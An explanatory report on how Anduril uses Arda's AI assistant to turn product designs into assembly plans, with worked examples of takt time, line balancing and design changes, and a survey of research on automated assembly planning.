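# Anduril's use of Arda's AI assistant in defense manufacturing

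## Who are Anduril and Arda, and what work lies between a design and a finished product?

On 20 October 2026 Arda Industries, a startup that makes AI software for factories, launched publicly after a period of working without publicity and named Anduril Industries as its first customer. Anduril, an American maker of drones, missiles and other military hardware, uses Arda's assistant to turn product designs into plans and instructions for its assembly lines. Arda also calls Anduril its "design partner", meaning an early customer that uses an unfinished product and helps to shape it. The companies had worked together for about a year by the launch, according to a post by Arda's co-founder Bob McGrew reproduced in *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Nearly all the public evidence about the arrangement comes from the two companies.

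### The two companies

Anduril launched in June 2017. Its first product was a solar-powered surveillance tower, which US Customs and Border Protection now uses to watch the border. According to Garfinkle's *Inside Anduril* (Fortune, 2026), its products now also include the Altius drone, the Barracuda missile, an autonomous submarine called Ghost Shark, and Lattice, software that connects these products with one another and with other makers' sensors. Anduril also makes Fury, an uncrewed jet it has entered in a US Air Force program for aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. *Anduril and DRA announce multi-year deal to deploy AI-native manufacturing software* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview with Anduril's co-founder and chief operating officer, Matt Grimm, puts the catalog at 30 core products with hundreds of variants. That count is best treated as approximate,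 since the summary's headline misnames Arda as "DRA".

Anduril prefers to develop a product with its own money and then sell it, whereas a traditional defense contractor usually waits for a government to order a weapon and pay for its development. Anduril emphasized this in testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its co-founder Palmer Luckey said in Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026) that if the company won contracts first and then needed three years to deliver, the war it hoped to deter might already have begun. The approach is expensive. Anduril is not yet profitable, and Garfinkle reports that its new factories could take decades to pay for themselves. The approach also means that products reach customers early and keep changing. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told Garfinkle that when he asks buyers whether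 they want a system as it stands or would rather wait another year, they almost always take it as it stands.

Anduril had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 and projected $4.3 billion for 2026. Its headcount grew from more than 8,000 in May 2026 to 12,000 by December, according to Globes' *US defense-tech giant Anduril opens Tel Aviv office* (2026). A sale of employees' shares in October valued the company at about $90 billion, a figure Anduril confirmed, according to Dina's *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026). The US Defense Department is among its largest customers.

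Arda is far younger and smaller than Anduril. McGrew, formerly the head of research at OpenAI, started it in 2025. His co-founders include Augustus Odena, who helped create the AI company Adept, and Alex Mark and Jacob Frick, two former engineers from the data company Palantir, according to UA.News' *Arda raises $230 million at a $1.5 billion valuation*. Arda has raised $232 million, in a first round of $72 million and a second of $160 million that valued the company at $1.5 billion. CNBC rounded the total to $230 million, and other outlets copied that figure. The venture firm Founders Fund co-led the first round, and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, is a partner there. Anduril therefore has ties to Arda beyond being its customer, though its praise for the software may be sincere.

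McGrew told CNBC that Arda's product "does for manufacturing engineers what Claude or Cursor does for programmers". Claude and Cursor are AI tools that write and revise code on request. Most people are less familiar with what manufacturing engineers do than with what programmers do.

### From a CAD file to the factory floor

A manufacturing engineer decides how a factory will build a product that someone else has designed, including the order of the steps, the tools, and where on the line each step happens. The tray that holds the battery in a small drone will serve as an example. The drone and its numbers are imaginary, but the tasks are ones Anduril lists in its job advertisements.

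A design engineer first draws the tray in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The resulting CAD file models the tray's shape, a folded sheet of aluminum with four screw holes and a slot for the power cable. A larger model of the whole drone specifies the tray's position. Neither model has to include the order of assembly. The software shows every part in its final position, and a designer can easily put a screw where no screwdriver will reach it.

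Filip Aronshtein blames this on the gap between the two jobs. In Xometry's *Model-Based Work Instructions*, he argued that mechanical engineers are often brilliant at CAD but know little about the factory that will build their designs. He has a commercial interest in the problem, as chief executive of Dirac, a startup that sells software for writing assembly instructions. Anduril tries to close the gap from the design side. Grimm told reporters that its engineers think about production from the first prototype, and *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026) gives examples: aluminum in place of titanium, composite techniques from the makers of recreational boats, and a business-jet engine for Fury because suppliers and mechanics already know it. These choices make a product easier to build, but someone still has to work out how to build it.

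That work begins with the parts list, or bill of materials. The designer's version, the engineering bill of materials (EBOM), groups parts by what they do, so the tray appears under "power", next to the battery, the cable and four screws. A factory needs the same parts grouped by when workers will use them, so the manufacturing engineer draws up a second list, the manufacturing bill of materials (MBOM). There, the tray and its rubber pads form a small sub-assembly that one worker prepares in advance, and the screws belong to a kit for a particular point on the line. The thread-locking glue, which the designer may never have listed, gets its own entry. Companies usually keep both lists in product lifecycle management (PLM) software, which stores a product's designs, parts lists and revisions. In *Manufacturing Engineer*, an advertisement for a job on its subsea robotics team, Anduril asks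 for someone to translate the EBOM into an MBOM and maintain the MBOM in Teamcenter, a PLM program from Siemens.

The next step is the process plan, the full plan for building the product. It covers the operations, their order, the tools, the checks and where the work happens. The cable's connector sits behind the tray, so the worker has to install the cable first, then lower the tray into the airframe, drive the four screws, slide in the battery and test the connection. The screws enter from below, so the airframe must lie upside down without rocking or getting scratched. The engineer designs a padded cradle for it. The cradle is a fixture, a device that holds a part in position while someone works on it. Fixtures can require substantial engineering themselves, and Anduril's subsea job advertisement lists lifting calculations and load tests among the duties.

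The plan must then divide the work among stations. A station is a place on the line where workers do a fixed set of operations before the product moves on. For Fury, Anduril planned 22 of them in sequence at its Ohio factory, according to the TBPN Digest summary. How much work fits into one station depends on the pace of the line. Suppose the drone factory has 450 working minutes in a day and must finish five drones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the takt time, the longest that any station may take over one unit:

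450 minutes ÷ 5 drones = 90 minutes per drone

The line keeps up if the station that fits the tray takes 84 minutes for all its operations. At 95 minutes, drones pile up in front of it while the next station waits, and the factory misses its target however fast the other stations work.

Last, the engineer writes the work instructions, the step-by-step directions, usually with pictures, that the assembly worker follows. To attach a tray, for example, a worker who has never seen one needs to know exactly which edge faces the nose, which screws to take from the kit, how tight to make them and in what order. At many factories the worker reads the instructions on a screen connected to a manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that directs and records work on the factory floor. The MES also holds the routing, which is each unit's path between stations, and records checks, such as the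 tightness of each screw on each drone. In *Senior Manufacturing Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a post in Costa Mesa, California, Anduril asks the engineer to write work instructions, quality plans and inspection requirements and to manage them in its MES.

The same person often does all of this. In another advertisement, titled *Manufacturing Engineer*, Anduril sought one engineer to handle parts lists, instructions, tool design and the layout of work areas at its North Carolina plant, which makes aircraft structures. The Costa Mesa job required at least eight years' experience and offered between $146,000 and $220,000 a year, plus shares.

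### What one design change sets off

Suppose the battery supplier releases a better model that is slightly longer. The designer stretches the tray to fit and adds two screws to hold the extra weight. This might take an afternoon in CAD. But the longer tray now extends under a bracket that carries the radio, and the bracket hides one of the new screws.

The manufacturing engineer first has to update the manufacturing parts list, since the kit now needs six screws and the new tray. The order of assembly also has to change. Workers used to fit the radio bracket at the third station, before the tray was installed at the fourth, but nobody can reach the hidden screw with the bracket in place. The bracket must therefore be fitted after the tray, at the fourth station. It takes eight minutes and the two extra screws take three, which raises that station's time from 84 minutes to 95, over the limit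 of 90. If the fifth station has seven minutes to spare and room for the test equipment, the engineer can move the seven-minute connection test there, which brings the fourth station down to 88 minutes.

The cradle also needs attention, because one of its clamps grips the airframe where the longer tray now ends. Three stations need new instructions and pictures, although the designer changed only one part. The inspection plan must include six tightness readings instead of four, and the routing in the MES must match the new division of work.

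The engineer also has to decide which drone will be the first built to the new design, because half-built drones are already on the line and the storeroom is full of old trays. The right parts and instructions must then arrive at each station together. Anduril calls this moment the "incorporation point" and expects its engineers to keep parts lists current up to it. A mistake here is easy to make and hard to spot, because a worker with a new tray and old instructions will drive four screws, find nothing wrong, and pass on a drone whose battery can work loose.

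None of these steps is difficult alone, but each depends on the others, and changes keep coming. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing*, Anduril has held up Tesla as a model for putting dozens of engineering changes a week into lines that are already running. At that rate, a factory would go through some version of the battery-tray exercise several times a day. Anduril says that before it had Arda, it needed ten hours to write even a basic set of work instructions.

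### Manual and automated lines

The drone line in this example is manual, meaning that people assemble the drones using hand tools, power tools and fixtures. On an automated line, robots and other machines do the assembly. Many real lines mix the two, for example by having a person load parts into a machine that drives the screws, but the distinction matters a lot when a design changes.

A person who has fitted four screws can fit six after reading a new page and practicing a few times. If the tray sits a little crooked, the worker straightens it without being told. A conventional robot repeats programmed movements and needs every part to be in the expected place. For the longer tray, engineers would have to reprogram the arm, perhaps build a new gripper and parts feeder, and then test the whole cell again for accuracy and safety. Mind Robotics, which builds AI-controlled industrial robots,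 similarly holds that existing robots can manage repeatable tasks on parts of consistent dimensions, but that a large share of factory work calls for human dexterity and adaptation, according to SVDaily's *Mind Robotics Rakes In $500 Million* (2026). Schimpf has also pointed out that human labor is still much cheaper than setting up robots, according to Semafor, which interviewed him.

In his CNBC interview, quoted in The News International's *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing*, McGrew said that when a design changes, a company can retrain a person in a day but needs three to six months to change the automation. These are round figures from someone whose business is shortening both delays, and the real gap must vary greatly with the product. The one-day figure also leaves out the engineering work that comes before retraining. Before anyone can retrain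 a worker on the longer tray, an engineer has to revise the order of assembly, rebalance the stations and rewrite the instructions. On a manual line, that preparation may well take longer than the retraining. Arda sells software for this preparation today, and McGrew says the company will next build automated lines that a factory can rearrange as quickly as it can retrain people.

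## What does Arda's assistant do for Anduril's engineers?

Arda's assistant drafts most of what a manufacturing engineer would otherwise write by hand, including the order of assembly and the work instructions. McGrew describes it as "a user interface and an agent". An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the previous one. The interface is the screen where engineers inspect and correct the agent's work. Anduril runs the assistant inside ArsenalOS, its own manufacturing software.

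Nexithon Technologies' *Arda Raises $232M to Make Factories Reconfigure at Software Speed* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the workflow. The article appeared on an investment website and relies on statements by the two companies. Dina gives a shorter account that largely agrees. Neither company appears to have published a demonstration, a sample plan or an account by an engineer who uses the software, so most of the detail is not public. The imaginary battery tray can illustrate what each step has to involve.

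### From design files to work instructions

The agent starts from CAD files, PDFs, data from the PLM software and the product's requirements. Factory PDFs tend to hold information missing from the other systems, such as the battery supplier's handling rules or a drawing's note on how tight the screws should be. A requirement might be that the battery must stay in place during a hard landing. Design engineers made all of these decisions earlier. The manufacturing engineer mainly has to make sure the agent has the right files, because one outdated PDF could cause errors in every later step.

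The agent uses these files to build a single model, or structured description, of the product and its parts. In the model, the tray is one item with links to its shape, its revision, its screws and the battery it holds. Much of the work is matching entries that refer to the same part. The same screw may be listed by size in the CAD file, by a supplier's number in the parts list and only as "tray screw" in a PDF. When the files conflict, for example if the CAD file has six screws and the parts list has four, a person should resolve the difference, since either file could be out of date.

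The agent next works out an assembly order, mostly by finding which parts would block others from being installed, as the tray would block the cable. Other constraints have little to do with shape. For example, a worker may need both hands to hold a stiff cable in place, leaving no hand free for the tray. An engineer who has watched people build drones will think of this, and should decide whether the proposed order suits the workers who will follow it.

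The agent then turns the order into operations and assigns tools, fixtures and quality checks to each. For attaching the tray, it assigns a torque screwdriver, the padded cradle and a tightness reading for every screw. The engineer decides whether those checks are enough. It is unclear whether the agent can also design a new cradle. Designing a fixture and showing that it will bear the load is much harder than picking one from a list.

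Laying out the stations requires facts about the product and the factory, including the takt time, the floor space and the tools at each bench. The inputs that Nexithon Technologies lists mostly describe the product, so engineers or other software must supply the rest. Dirac, the instruction-software company that Aronshtein runs, sells Anduril a competing product and is more explicit about including factory data. Dirac (2026) lists stations, tools and the flow of materials as parts of the same model as the product's geometry. Arda may well do something similar. With either company's software, the engineer has to judge whether the layout would work in the actual building, where a pillar or a shared crane may get in the way.

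The visual work instructions come last. For the tray, these might be a few pages with a picture of the upturned airframe, the tray in a bright color, and numbered arrows for the screws. Software that has a 3D model of the product can draw these pictures before anyone has built the first unit. This is probably the most welcome part of the workflow. According to Dirac, more than 100 manufacturing engineers at Anduril used to spend about half their time writing and updating instructions by hand, and every design update required new screenshots and manual checks. Dirac has an interest in making the old method look bad, but its account is believable because illustrated manuals are tedious to keep up to date.

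Nexithon Technologies reports that engineers review and refine each step. Catching mistakes early saves them time. If the agent puts the tray before the cable, the mistake carries over into the station layout and every page of instructions. An engineer who notices it in the assembly order only has to correct one line. If the mistake isn't noticed until the instructions are finished, the agent can easily redo everything, but the engineer has to review it all again. The companies have not explained whether the agent pauses for approval after each step or delivers a complete draft. Engineers still seem to be responsible for the result, since Anduril's job advertisements continue to ask them to write the instructions and quality plans.

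### How a design change could reach a moving line

Suppose the designer now lengthens the tray and adds the two screws. The agent reads the new CAD file and compares it with its existing model of the drone. Since the model links the tray to every operation that involves it, the agent can trace the effects of the change without starting again. If the software works as the companies describe, it would spot the hidden screw and propose fitting the radio bracket after the tray and moving the connection test to the fifth station, the same fixes an engineer would work out by hand. It would also update the pictures and checks and flag the clamp on the cradle.

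Grimm said that Arda helps Anduril's engineers "catch potential issues sooner", and he may have had issues like the hidden screw in mind. If the engineer learns of the screw while the designer is still drawing, they can move it and leave the bracket where it was. If the engineer learns of it later, he or she has to decide whether to accept the agent's proposal, and the files may not show whether the fifth station has room for the test equipment or whether the worker there knows how to use it.

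Dina reports that a design change can then reach the factory floor without stopping production. Neither company has explained how, but in factories an engineer commonly prepares the new plan while the line keeps following the old one, then switches over one unit at a time. If the engineer chooses drone 200 as the first to get the longer tray, drone 199 follows the old plan to the end of the line, while drone 200, one station behind it, follows the new plan from the start.

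| | Drone 199 (old tray) | Drone 200 (new tray) |
|---|---|---|
| Station 3 | Worker fits the radio bracket | Worker leaves the bracket off |
| Station 4 | Tray, four screws, battery, connection test: 84 minutes | Tray, six screws, battery, radio bracket: 88 minutes |
| Station 5 | Usual work | Usual work plus the seven-minute connection test |

No station needs more than 90 minutes for either drone, so the line never has to wait. The worker at the fourth station finishes drone 199 with six minutes to spare, which is enough time to move the clamp on the cradle. Drone 200 then arrives with a kit containing the new tray, and the station's screen shows the new instructions. For this to work, the factory has to track each drone by its serial number, because for an hour or two, two neighboring stations need instructions for different designs.

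The agent speeds up only the preparation. People still have to order the trays, alter the cradle and practice the new sequence. If the trays arrive late, the engineer must start using them on a later drone, and a plan that took minutes to draft may sit unused for weeks. Some changes should be made even if that means stopping the line. For example, if the old trays had started to crack in flight, nobody should build drone 199 with one just to keep production moving.

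### Where the comparison with Claude and Cursor fails

McGrew's comparison with programmers' tools describes well how the engineer's day changes. A programmer with a coding agent uses ordinary words to ask for a change. The agent finds and edits the relevant files, then submits the result for approval.

Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* describes a typical case. An employee at Sentry, a software company, asked its coding agent, Junior, to remove an experimental feature that had turned out badly. The employee did not say where the code was, so Junior searched old conversations for its location, deleted the code and submitted the change. The employee glanced at the change and approved it, and a few minutes later Junior merged it into the company's code. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the employee's time.

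Like coding, process planning involves many files that depend on one another, so a small change to one forces tedious changes to the rest. In both jobs, a person can make the decision and leave the tedious work to an assistant. But the Sentry employee barely read the code, and didn't need to, because automated tests would probably catch any bug and someone could fix the rest later. Junior also deals with failed tests by itself. Like other coding agents, it can run a program, read the error message and try again many times before a person looks at the result. This makes uneven work tolerable, and the same employee says that Junior's output is sometimes good and sometimes "utter garbage".

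A process plan has no test of that kind. Software can check some of it, such as whether the tray hits the airframe on the way in, whether a screwdriver of a given length fits, and whether the times add up. It will have much more trouble predicting that the cable stiffens in a cold building or that the worker's hand will cover the screw hole. The real test is building the product. Trying out just the fourth station's new work takes a worker 88 minutes, requires a spare airframe, and gives the engineer one result. In that time, a coding agent could run more than 500 software tests that take ten seconds each.

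Mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can often restore the previous version of a program with a single command. If a factory discovers an error in the new instructions after finishing drone 230, it must find, open and repair 31 drones, some of which may already be with the customer. The engineer's review must therefore catch many of the errors that automated tests would catch for a programmer, and a review as quick as the one that was good enough at Sentry would be reckless for a battery tray.

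The comparison may also overstate how well prepared the AI is for the job. Language models learned to program from a vast amount of public code, but manufacturers rarely publish their process plans, and weapons makers have particular reasons not to. This could be one reason Arda spent a year building its product with Anduril. Real plans and engineers' corrections to the agent's drafts would be excellent training data, if Anduril lets Arda use them that way.

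### The models, and the earlier report of a video model

The assistant runs on Arda's own models, open-source models and some frontier models, according to UA.News, citing CNBC. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and their makers mostly sell access to them as an online service. Open-source models are free to download, so a company can run them on its own computers.

Arda has not explained how it divides the work among the models. It might, for example, use a general model to read PDFs and write instructions, and its own model to reason about how parts fit together. The choice matters to Anduril because it would have to send missile drawings to any outside service and be satisfied with that service's security. The drawings could stay inside the company if the model ran on Anduril's computers.

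In March 2026, when Arda was still working without publicity, the Wall Street Journal had described something rather different, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Arda was developing a video model to analyze footage from factory floors, and would use it to train robots to run factories autonomously. The company's software would also coordinate machines and people from product design to finished goods. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* (2026) quotes the Journal article at length, and PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* summarizes it.

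The product Arda launched in October starts from design files, and people do the assembly. Design files exist before anyone has built the item, so an agent can plan from them on the first day. Footage is available only after someone has started building, but it captures details the files leave out, such as how a worker tilts a tray to get it past a cable.

Mind Robotics, which makes industrial robots, already collects this kind of footage. Big Technology's *Rivian CEO* reports that workers in the carmaker Rivian's factories wear cameras while other cameras film them, and that the recordings feed the AI models behind Mind's robots. RJ Scaringe, who runs Rivian and founded Mind, said such models let robots learn general skills.

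The March and October accounts may describe two stages of one plan. Nexithon Technologies reports that Arda is prototyping agents that program robots to carry out its assembly plans, one station at a time, and that it will spend some of its new funding on robotics models. In that case, the assembly plan would specify that the tray goes in after the cable, and a model that learns from video would help a robot install it. The Journal's sources may instead have described an ambition that Arda has since changed. Arda does not appear to have said which explanation is correct.

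### What the companies have not disclosed

The biggest unknown is how widely Anduril uses the assistant, because the companies have not named the products or sites. In March, Stone listed Anduril production sites in Mississippi, Australia, Rhode Island, Colorado, Atlanta, North Carolina and Southern California, in addition to the new Ohio factory. Anduril expected the Ohio factory to produce the Roadrunner interceptor, the Barracuda missiles and a classified program by the end of the year, as well as Fury. The assistant might be planning all of these products or just one drone at one site. It would probably be most useful for products that are new or change often, since a design that stays the same needs few new plans.

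The number of engineers who use the assistant is also unknown. Dirac's figure of more than 100 manufacturing engineers is a rough guide to how many could have used such a tool at the start of 2026, though Anduril has grown a lot since. Dirac also says that Anduril chose Dirac as its core partner for AI-written work instructions across its factories, so it is hard to tell which instructions come from Arda's software and which from Dirac's.

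Nexithon Technologies notes that Arda has not disclosed its prices or its number of active deployments. DoNews' *Arda Industries获1.6亿美元A轮融资* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news brief, mentions a second user, an unnamed maker of power equipment for data centers. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Arda's stated plan to work with manufacturers in the data-center supply chain.

McGrew wrote in his launch post, which Dina reproduces, that the platform helps manufacturers "design and operate" manual assembly lines, but the reported workflow covers only design. Operating a line might mean showing workers their instructions, recording their checks or detecting when a station falls behind, all of which an MES can already do.

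The companies have not named the AI models either, or published any record of how engineers correct the agent's drafts. Such a record would be especially informative because it would show how much of the planning engineers still do. If they typically change one line in fifty, they are mostly checking the agent's work, but if they rewrite a third of it, they are still doing much of the planning themselves, with a faster start.

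## How can software work out an assembly order and divide it among stations?

Arda has not published its method. The closest thing to a technical description, a list of model types that UA.News relayed from CNBC, doesn't include how the models plan. Any software that does this job must find an order in which people can put the parts together, and must divide the work so that no station exceeds the takt time. Researchers have studied both problems for decades.

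### Why there are so many possible orders

A precedence constraint is a rule that one task must come before another. The battery tray supplied one, because the worker has to install the cable before the tray covers its connector. A second imaginary drone, built on a faster line, has seven tasks with these constraints:

| Task | Minutes | Must come after |
|---|---|---|
| A: frame | 8 | nothing |
| B: battery tray | 6 | A |
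| C: motors | 12 | A |
| D: wiring | 10 | B and C |
| E: computer | 5 | B |
| F: cover | 4 | D and E |
| G: test | 9 | F |

Without the constraints, workers could do the seven tasks in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders. The constraints leave five. The frame has to come first and the cover and test last, so only the four tasks in between can move. If the tray goes on before the motors, workers can do the other three tasks in three orders. If the motors go on first, the tray must follow, and then the wiring and the computer can go in either order.

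Anyone can work this out by hand for seven tasks, but the number of possible orders grows extremely fast as parts are added. Twenty parts can be assembled in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer checking a million per second would need 77,000 years to try them all. A real drone can easily have hundreds of parts.

A program can avoid much of this work because different orders often lead to the same half-built product. A frame with a tray and motors is the same object whichever went on first, so the program only has to plan the remaining steps once. *A Unified Framework for Automated Assembly Sequence and Production Line Planning* (Hartmann, Demetriades and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses this idea to build a network in which each point is a partly built product and each link represents making one joint. A product with J joints has at most J × 2^(J−1) links. An industrial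 product with 17 joints therefore has at most about 1.1 million links, compared with 356 trillion possible orders. Ruling out collisions and requiring workers to build up one assembly at a time reduced that product's network to 134,216 links.

The growth is still exponential, and three more joints would raise the maximum to about ten million. How the parts connect also matters a lot. *CAD-Based Relation Learning and Geometric-Symbolic Planning for Robotic Assembly* (Harlacher and Friedrich, 2026) gives formulas for the number of ways to split a product and its sub-assemblies. For 20 parts, there are 1,330 ways if each part connects to at most two others, as in a chain, and 1.7 billion if every part connects to every other. The paper also notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical planners therefore look for a good order without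 proving it is the best.

### Planning an assembly by taking it apart

A CAD file shows the finished product, so most planning software starts with the finished product and works backwards. *AssemblyBench* (2026), a collection of industrial objects for testing assembly software, uses this approach, called assembly by disassembly. The software loads the parts into a physics simulator, finds an order in which they can come off and a path for each one, and then reverses both. The paths can also be used for the animations in an instruction manual.

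Working backwards helps because removing a part never blocks another part. A planner that works forwards might install the tray early and detect only many steps later that the cable no longer goes in.

*End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (Von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge, 2026) describes a planner that starts from part shapes and produces an illustrated manual. The planner makes three checks before it removes a part, and the battery tray can illustrate them.

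The collision check searches for a path to remove the part without moving anything else. The battery slides out, but the cable can't be removed while the tray covers it. In the reversed plan, the cable therefore goes in before the tray.

The tool check places a 3D model of the screwdriver on each screw and detects anything the screwdriver would hit. With the longer tray, the screwdriver hits the radio bracket. The bracket has to come off before the screws, so in the reversed plan the worker installs the bracket after the tray.

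The stability check applies gravity to the remaining parts. Once the screws are out, the tray would fall from an upright airframe but rest safely in an upside-down one. The planner tries three resting positions and allows someone to hold up to two parts in place.

Many orders can pass all three checks, but some are much easier to follow than others. ASAP, a planner that Tian and colleagues presented in 2024, looked for any workable order. The newer planner also scores each order. It penalizes turning the product over, jumping between distant areas and holding loose parts, and it favors inserting parts from above. To save time, it keeps only the four best partial plans at each step.

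On 136 products of 5 to 30 parts, this reduced simulated assembly time by 35% compared with a simple rule that removes the outermost part first. But the simulated time is an estimate for a robot arm, and von Arx and colleagues tuned the scoring to that estimate. With scoring weights they set by hand, the reduction was 24%, which is probably the fairer figure. The evidence from people is very limited. One participant took about 50% longer with the simple rule's manual, but used the better manual last, after more practice.

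The planner also found no complete order for 148 of 295 products in a separate test of its running time. It rejected 119 of those at the start because the parts would not stay together. Many of these rejections probably happened because the models contained almost no screws. The planner was slow, averaging about three minutes for products with five parts and 43 minutes for those with 21 to 25.

Harlacher and Friedrich's planner uses a neural network to predict how the surfaces of neighboring parts fit together, for example whether one screws into the other. A person can correct the network's mistakes, and fixed rules then work out which way each part can move. The planner succeeded on 86% of the products in ASAP's test set, and its median planning time was less than a tenth of an existing planner's. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the samples and checks differed.

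### Dividing the work among stations

Suppose the factory has a 480-minute shift and must finish 24 drones. The takt time is 480 ÷ 24 = 20 minutes. The seven tasks take 54 minutes in total, which gives a lower bound on the number of stations:

54 ÷ 20 = 2.7, rounded up to 3

Assembly line balancing is the problem of finding the smallest number of stations that satisfies both the time limit and the precedence constraints. The lower bound ignores the precedence constraints and assumes that workers can stop in the middle of a task and pass the rest to the next station, so the actual minimum can be higher.

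*DGA2D* (2026), a paper on using language models to design algorithms, includes a simple method for line balancing. It goes through the tasks in a valid order and puts each one in the earliest station that has room, but never before a station that does one of its prerequisites. The result depends on the order. If the tray goes on before the motors and the other tasks follow alphabetically, the method needs four stations, with 19, 12, 14 and 9 minutes of work. If the motors go on first, three stations are enough:

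- Station 1: frame and motors (A + C), 20 minutes
- Station 2: battery tray and wiring (B + D), 16 minutes
- Station 3: computer, cover and test (E + F + G), 18 minutes

A worker might find the two orders equally easy, yet with this method one of them requires an extra station. This is a good reason to plan the order and the stations together, as Hartmann and colleagues do. Their software lets the user choose how much weight to give an easy sequence relative to even station times. For the product with 17 joints, the full calculation took between a few minutes and 4.7 hours. Considering only the most promising sequences made it up to about a thousand times faster, with results at or near the best possible.

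Suppose a redesigned tray takes 11 minutes to install instead of six. The total rises to 59 minutes. Since 59 ÷ 20 = 2.95, the lower bound is still three stations, but no division into three works.

The last station shows why. It must include the test, since every other task comes earlier. It can also take the cover and the computer, for a total of 18 minutes. Adding the wiring would push it over 20 minutes, even without the computer, and the frame, tray and motors all have to come before the wiring. The last station can therefore do at most 18 minutes of work. That leaves at least the frame, tray, motors and wiring, which take 8 + 11 + 12 + 10 = 41 minutes, for two stations that have only 40 minutes between them. The factory needs a fourth station:

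| Station | Old tray | New tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + C: 20 minutes | A + C: 20 minutes |
| 2 | B + D: 16 minutes | B + E: 16 minutes |
| 3 | E + F + G: 18 minutes | D + F: 14 minutes |
| 4 | not needed | G: 9 minutes |

The four stations now have 80 minutes for 59 minutes of work, so they are idle more than a quarter of the time. It would be cheaper to make the new tray one minute quicker to install, if the designer can do so. The second station could then do the tray and the wiring in exactly 20 minutes, and three stations would be enough again. Another cheaper option is to keep three stations and allow each one 21 minutes, which would take about 24 minutes of overtime to produce 24 drones. Planning software would be most useful if it pointed out these options, since an engineer who sees only a four-station plan may not realize that the fourth station is needed because of a single minute.

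The four-station plan in the table also moves three tasks, assuming that the new station goes at the end. The factory could instead insert a station between the second and third and move only the wiring to it. The stations would then have 20, 11, 10 and 18 minutes of work. This division is slightly less even, but fewer people have to learn new jobs and fewer tools have to move. *Multi-Worker Assembly Line Rebalancing with Relevance-Guided Configuration Preservation* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this tradeoff when the required pace of a manual line changes. It tries to preserve the most important parts of the existing arrangement while sharing time and physical strain fairly among the workers. *A Receding Horizon Control For General Assembly Line Balancing Problems* (2026) gives the sudden failure of a station as another reason to rebalance a line, besides a design change.

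### What language models add

None of these calculations needs a language model. Factories had automatic planning software long before such models existed, especially for machining, in which cutting tools shape a part. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that rule-based software can make planning 2 to 10 times faster, but describes it as brittle. Language models are more flexible and can read documents and write instructions. However, *WorkBenchMark* (Ma et al., 2026) notes that learned methods, including language models, usually can't guarantee that a plan is geometrically and physically possible. Recent research systems differ mainly in how much of the planning they leave to the language model.

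*Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program sorts the parts by their precedence constraints. The language model only writes the instructions. It receives the facts for one step at a time, writes one sentence, and is told not to add anything. The paper reports a single test, on a motor assembly with six kinds of parts. The instructions followed the right order and correctly called for four bolts tightened to 2.5 newton-meters. The one obvious error came from a simple word-matching rule, which put an electrical warning on the motor's metal bracket because its name contained "motor". A person must resolve such flags before the software will export the manual. The test is weak evidence about new products, because the software used a built-in description of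 the assembly instead of reading a CAD file.

Von Arx and colleagues leave the assembly order to the simulator, but use GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to name parts, choose tools and write instructions. The model looked at pictures of 158 IKEA furniture parts and decided whether each needed a screwdriver, a hex key or no tool. It was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always answering "no tool". It missed the need for a tool on 5.4% of the parts that required one, and most of its errors involved parts that looked ambiguous. GPT-5.4 also judged the finished manuals, checking whether each page conveyed facts such as the direction in which a part goes in. It found 77 of 127 such facts, or 104 after receiving an explanation of the page layout, though workers might find more or fewer.

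The system that gives language models the most freedom is AssemPlanner, from Tsinghua University. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AssemPlanner*, describe a group of agents that look up how to build a product, balance the line and assign parts and tools to each step. They tested it on 19 kinds of electrical connector, whose assembly involved 419 steps in total, and three experts judged the plans:

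| Examples given to the system | Correct steps | Completely correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 26% |
| One | 94% | 63% |
| Two | 97% | 68% |

The two percentages differ so much because an average plan has 22 steps, and one wrong step makes the whole plan wrong. Even with 97% of steps correct, an engineer would find about three wrong steps in every five plans. The typical errors were steps in the wrong order and mismatched parts or tools. A simulator or a check against the parts list could often catch these mistakes, so a system that combined the two approaches might do considerably better.

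AssemPlanner's task was also easier in one way than a manufacturing engineer's, because its knowledge base came from existing process documents that already gave the assembly order for each connector. When Zhang and colleagues removed the agent that consults the knowledge base, the system got nothing right. For a product that nobody has built before, it would have to work out the order itself.

In a test on a pressure valve with 12 assembly tasks, the agent that balances the line kept each of five stations to 247 seconds, within a limit of 250, after eight rounds of revising its answer. Most of the conventional search methods reached the same time, and one machine-learning method reached 243 seconds. The agent's main advantage is that an engineer can describe a new constraint in ordinary words. Conventional software can easily find an exact solution to a problem with only 12 tasks, so the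 test doesn't show how the agent would perform on a large line.

### What CAD files leave out

CAD files leave out much of the information a worker needs, and better planning methods can't make up for that. For example, a CAD model may show a cable as a rigid pipe in its final position, or not show it at all. Von Arx and colleagues' simulator treats every part as rigid, but only one of the five products in their IKEA collection has only rigid parts. Plastic clips have to bend as they snap into place, so the simulator treats them as permanently stuck.

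Glue causes different problems. It often has no shape in the model, so two glued parts may look as if they will fall apart. It also needs time to set, which the simple line-balancing calculation doesn't account for. If the drone's frame had to rest for 40 minutes before anyone could attach the motors, every station could still meet its 20-minute limit, but the factory would need somewhere to keep two unfinished frames.

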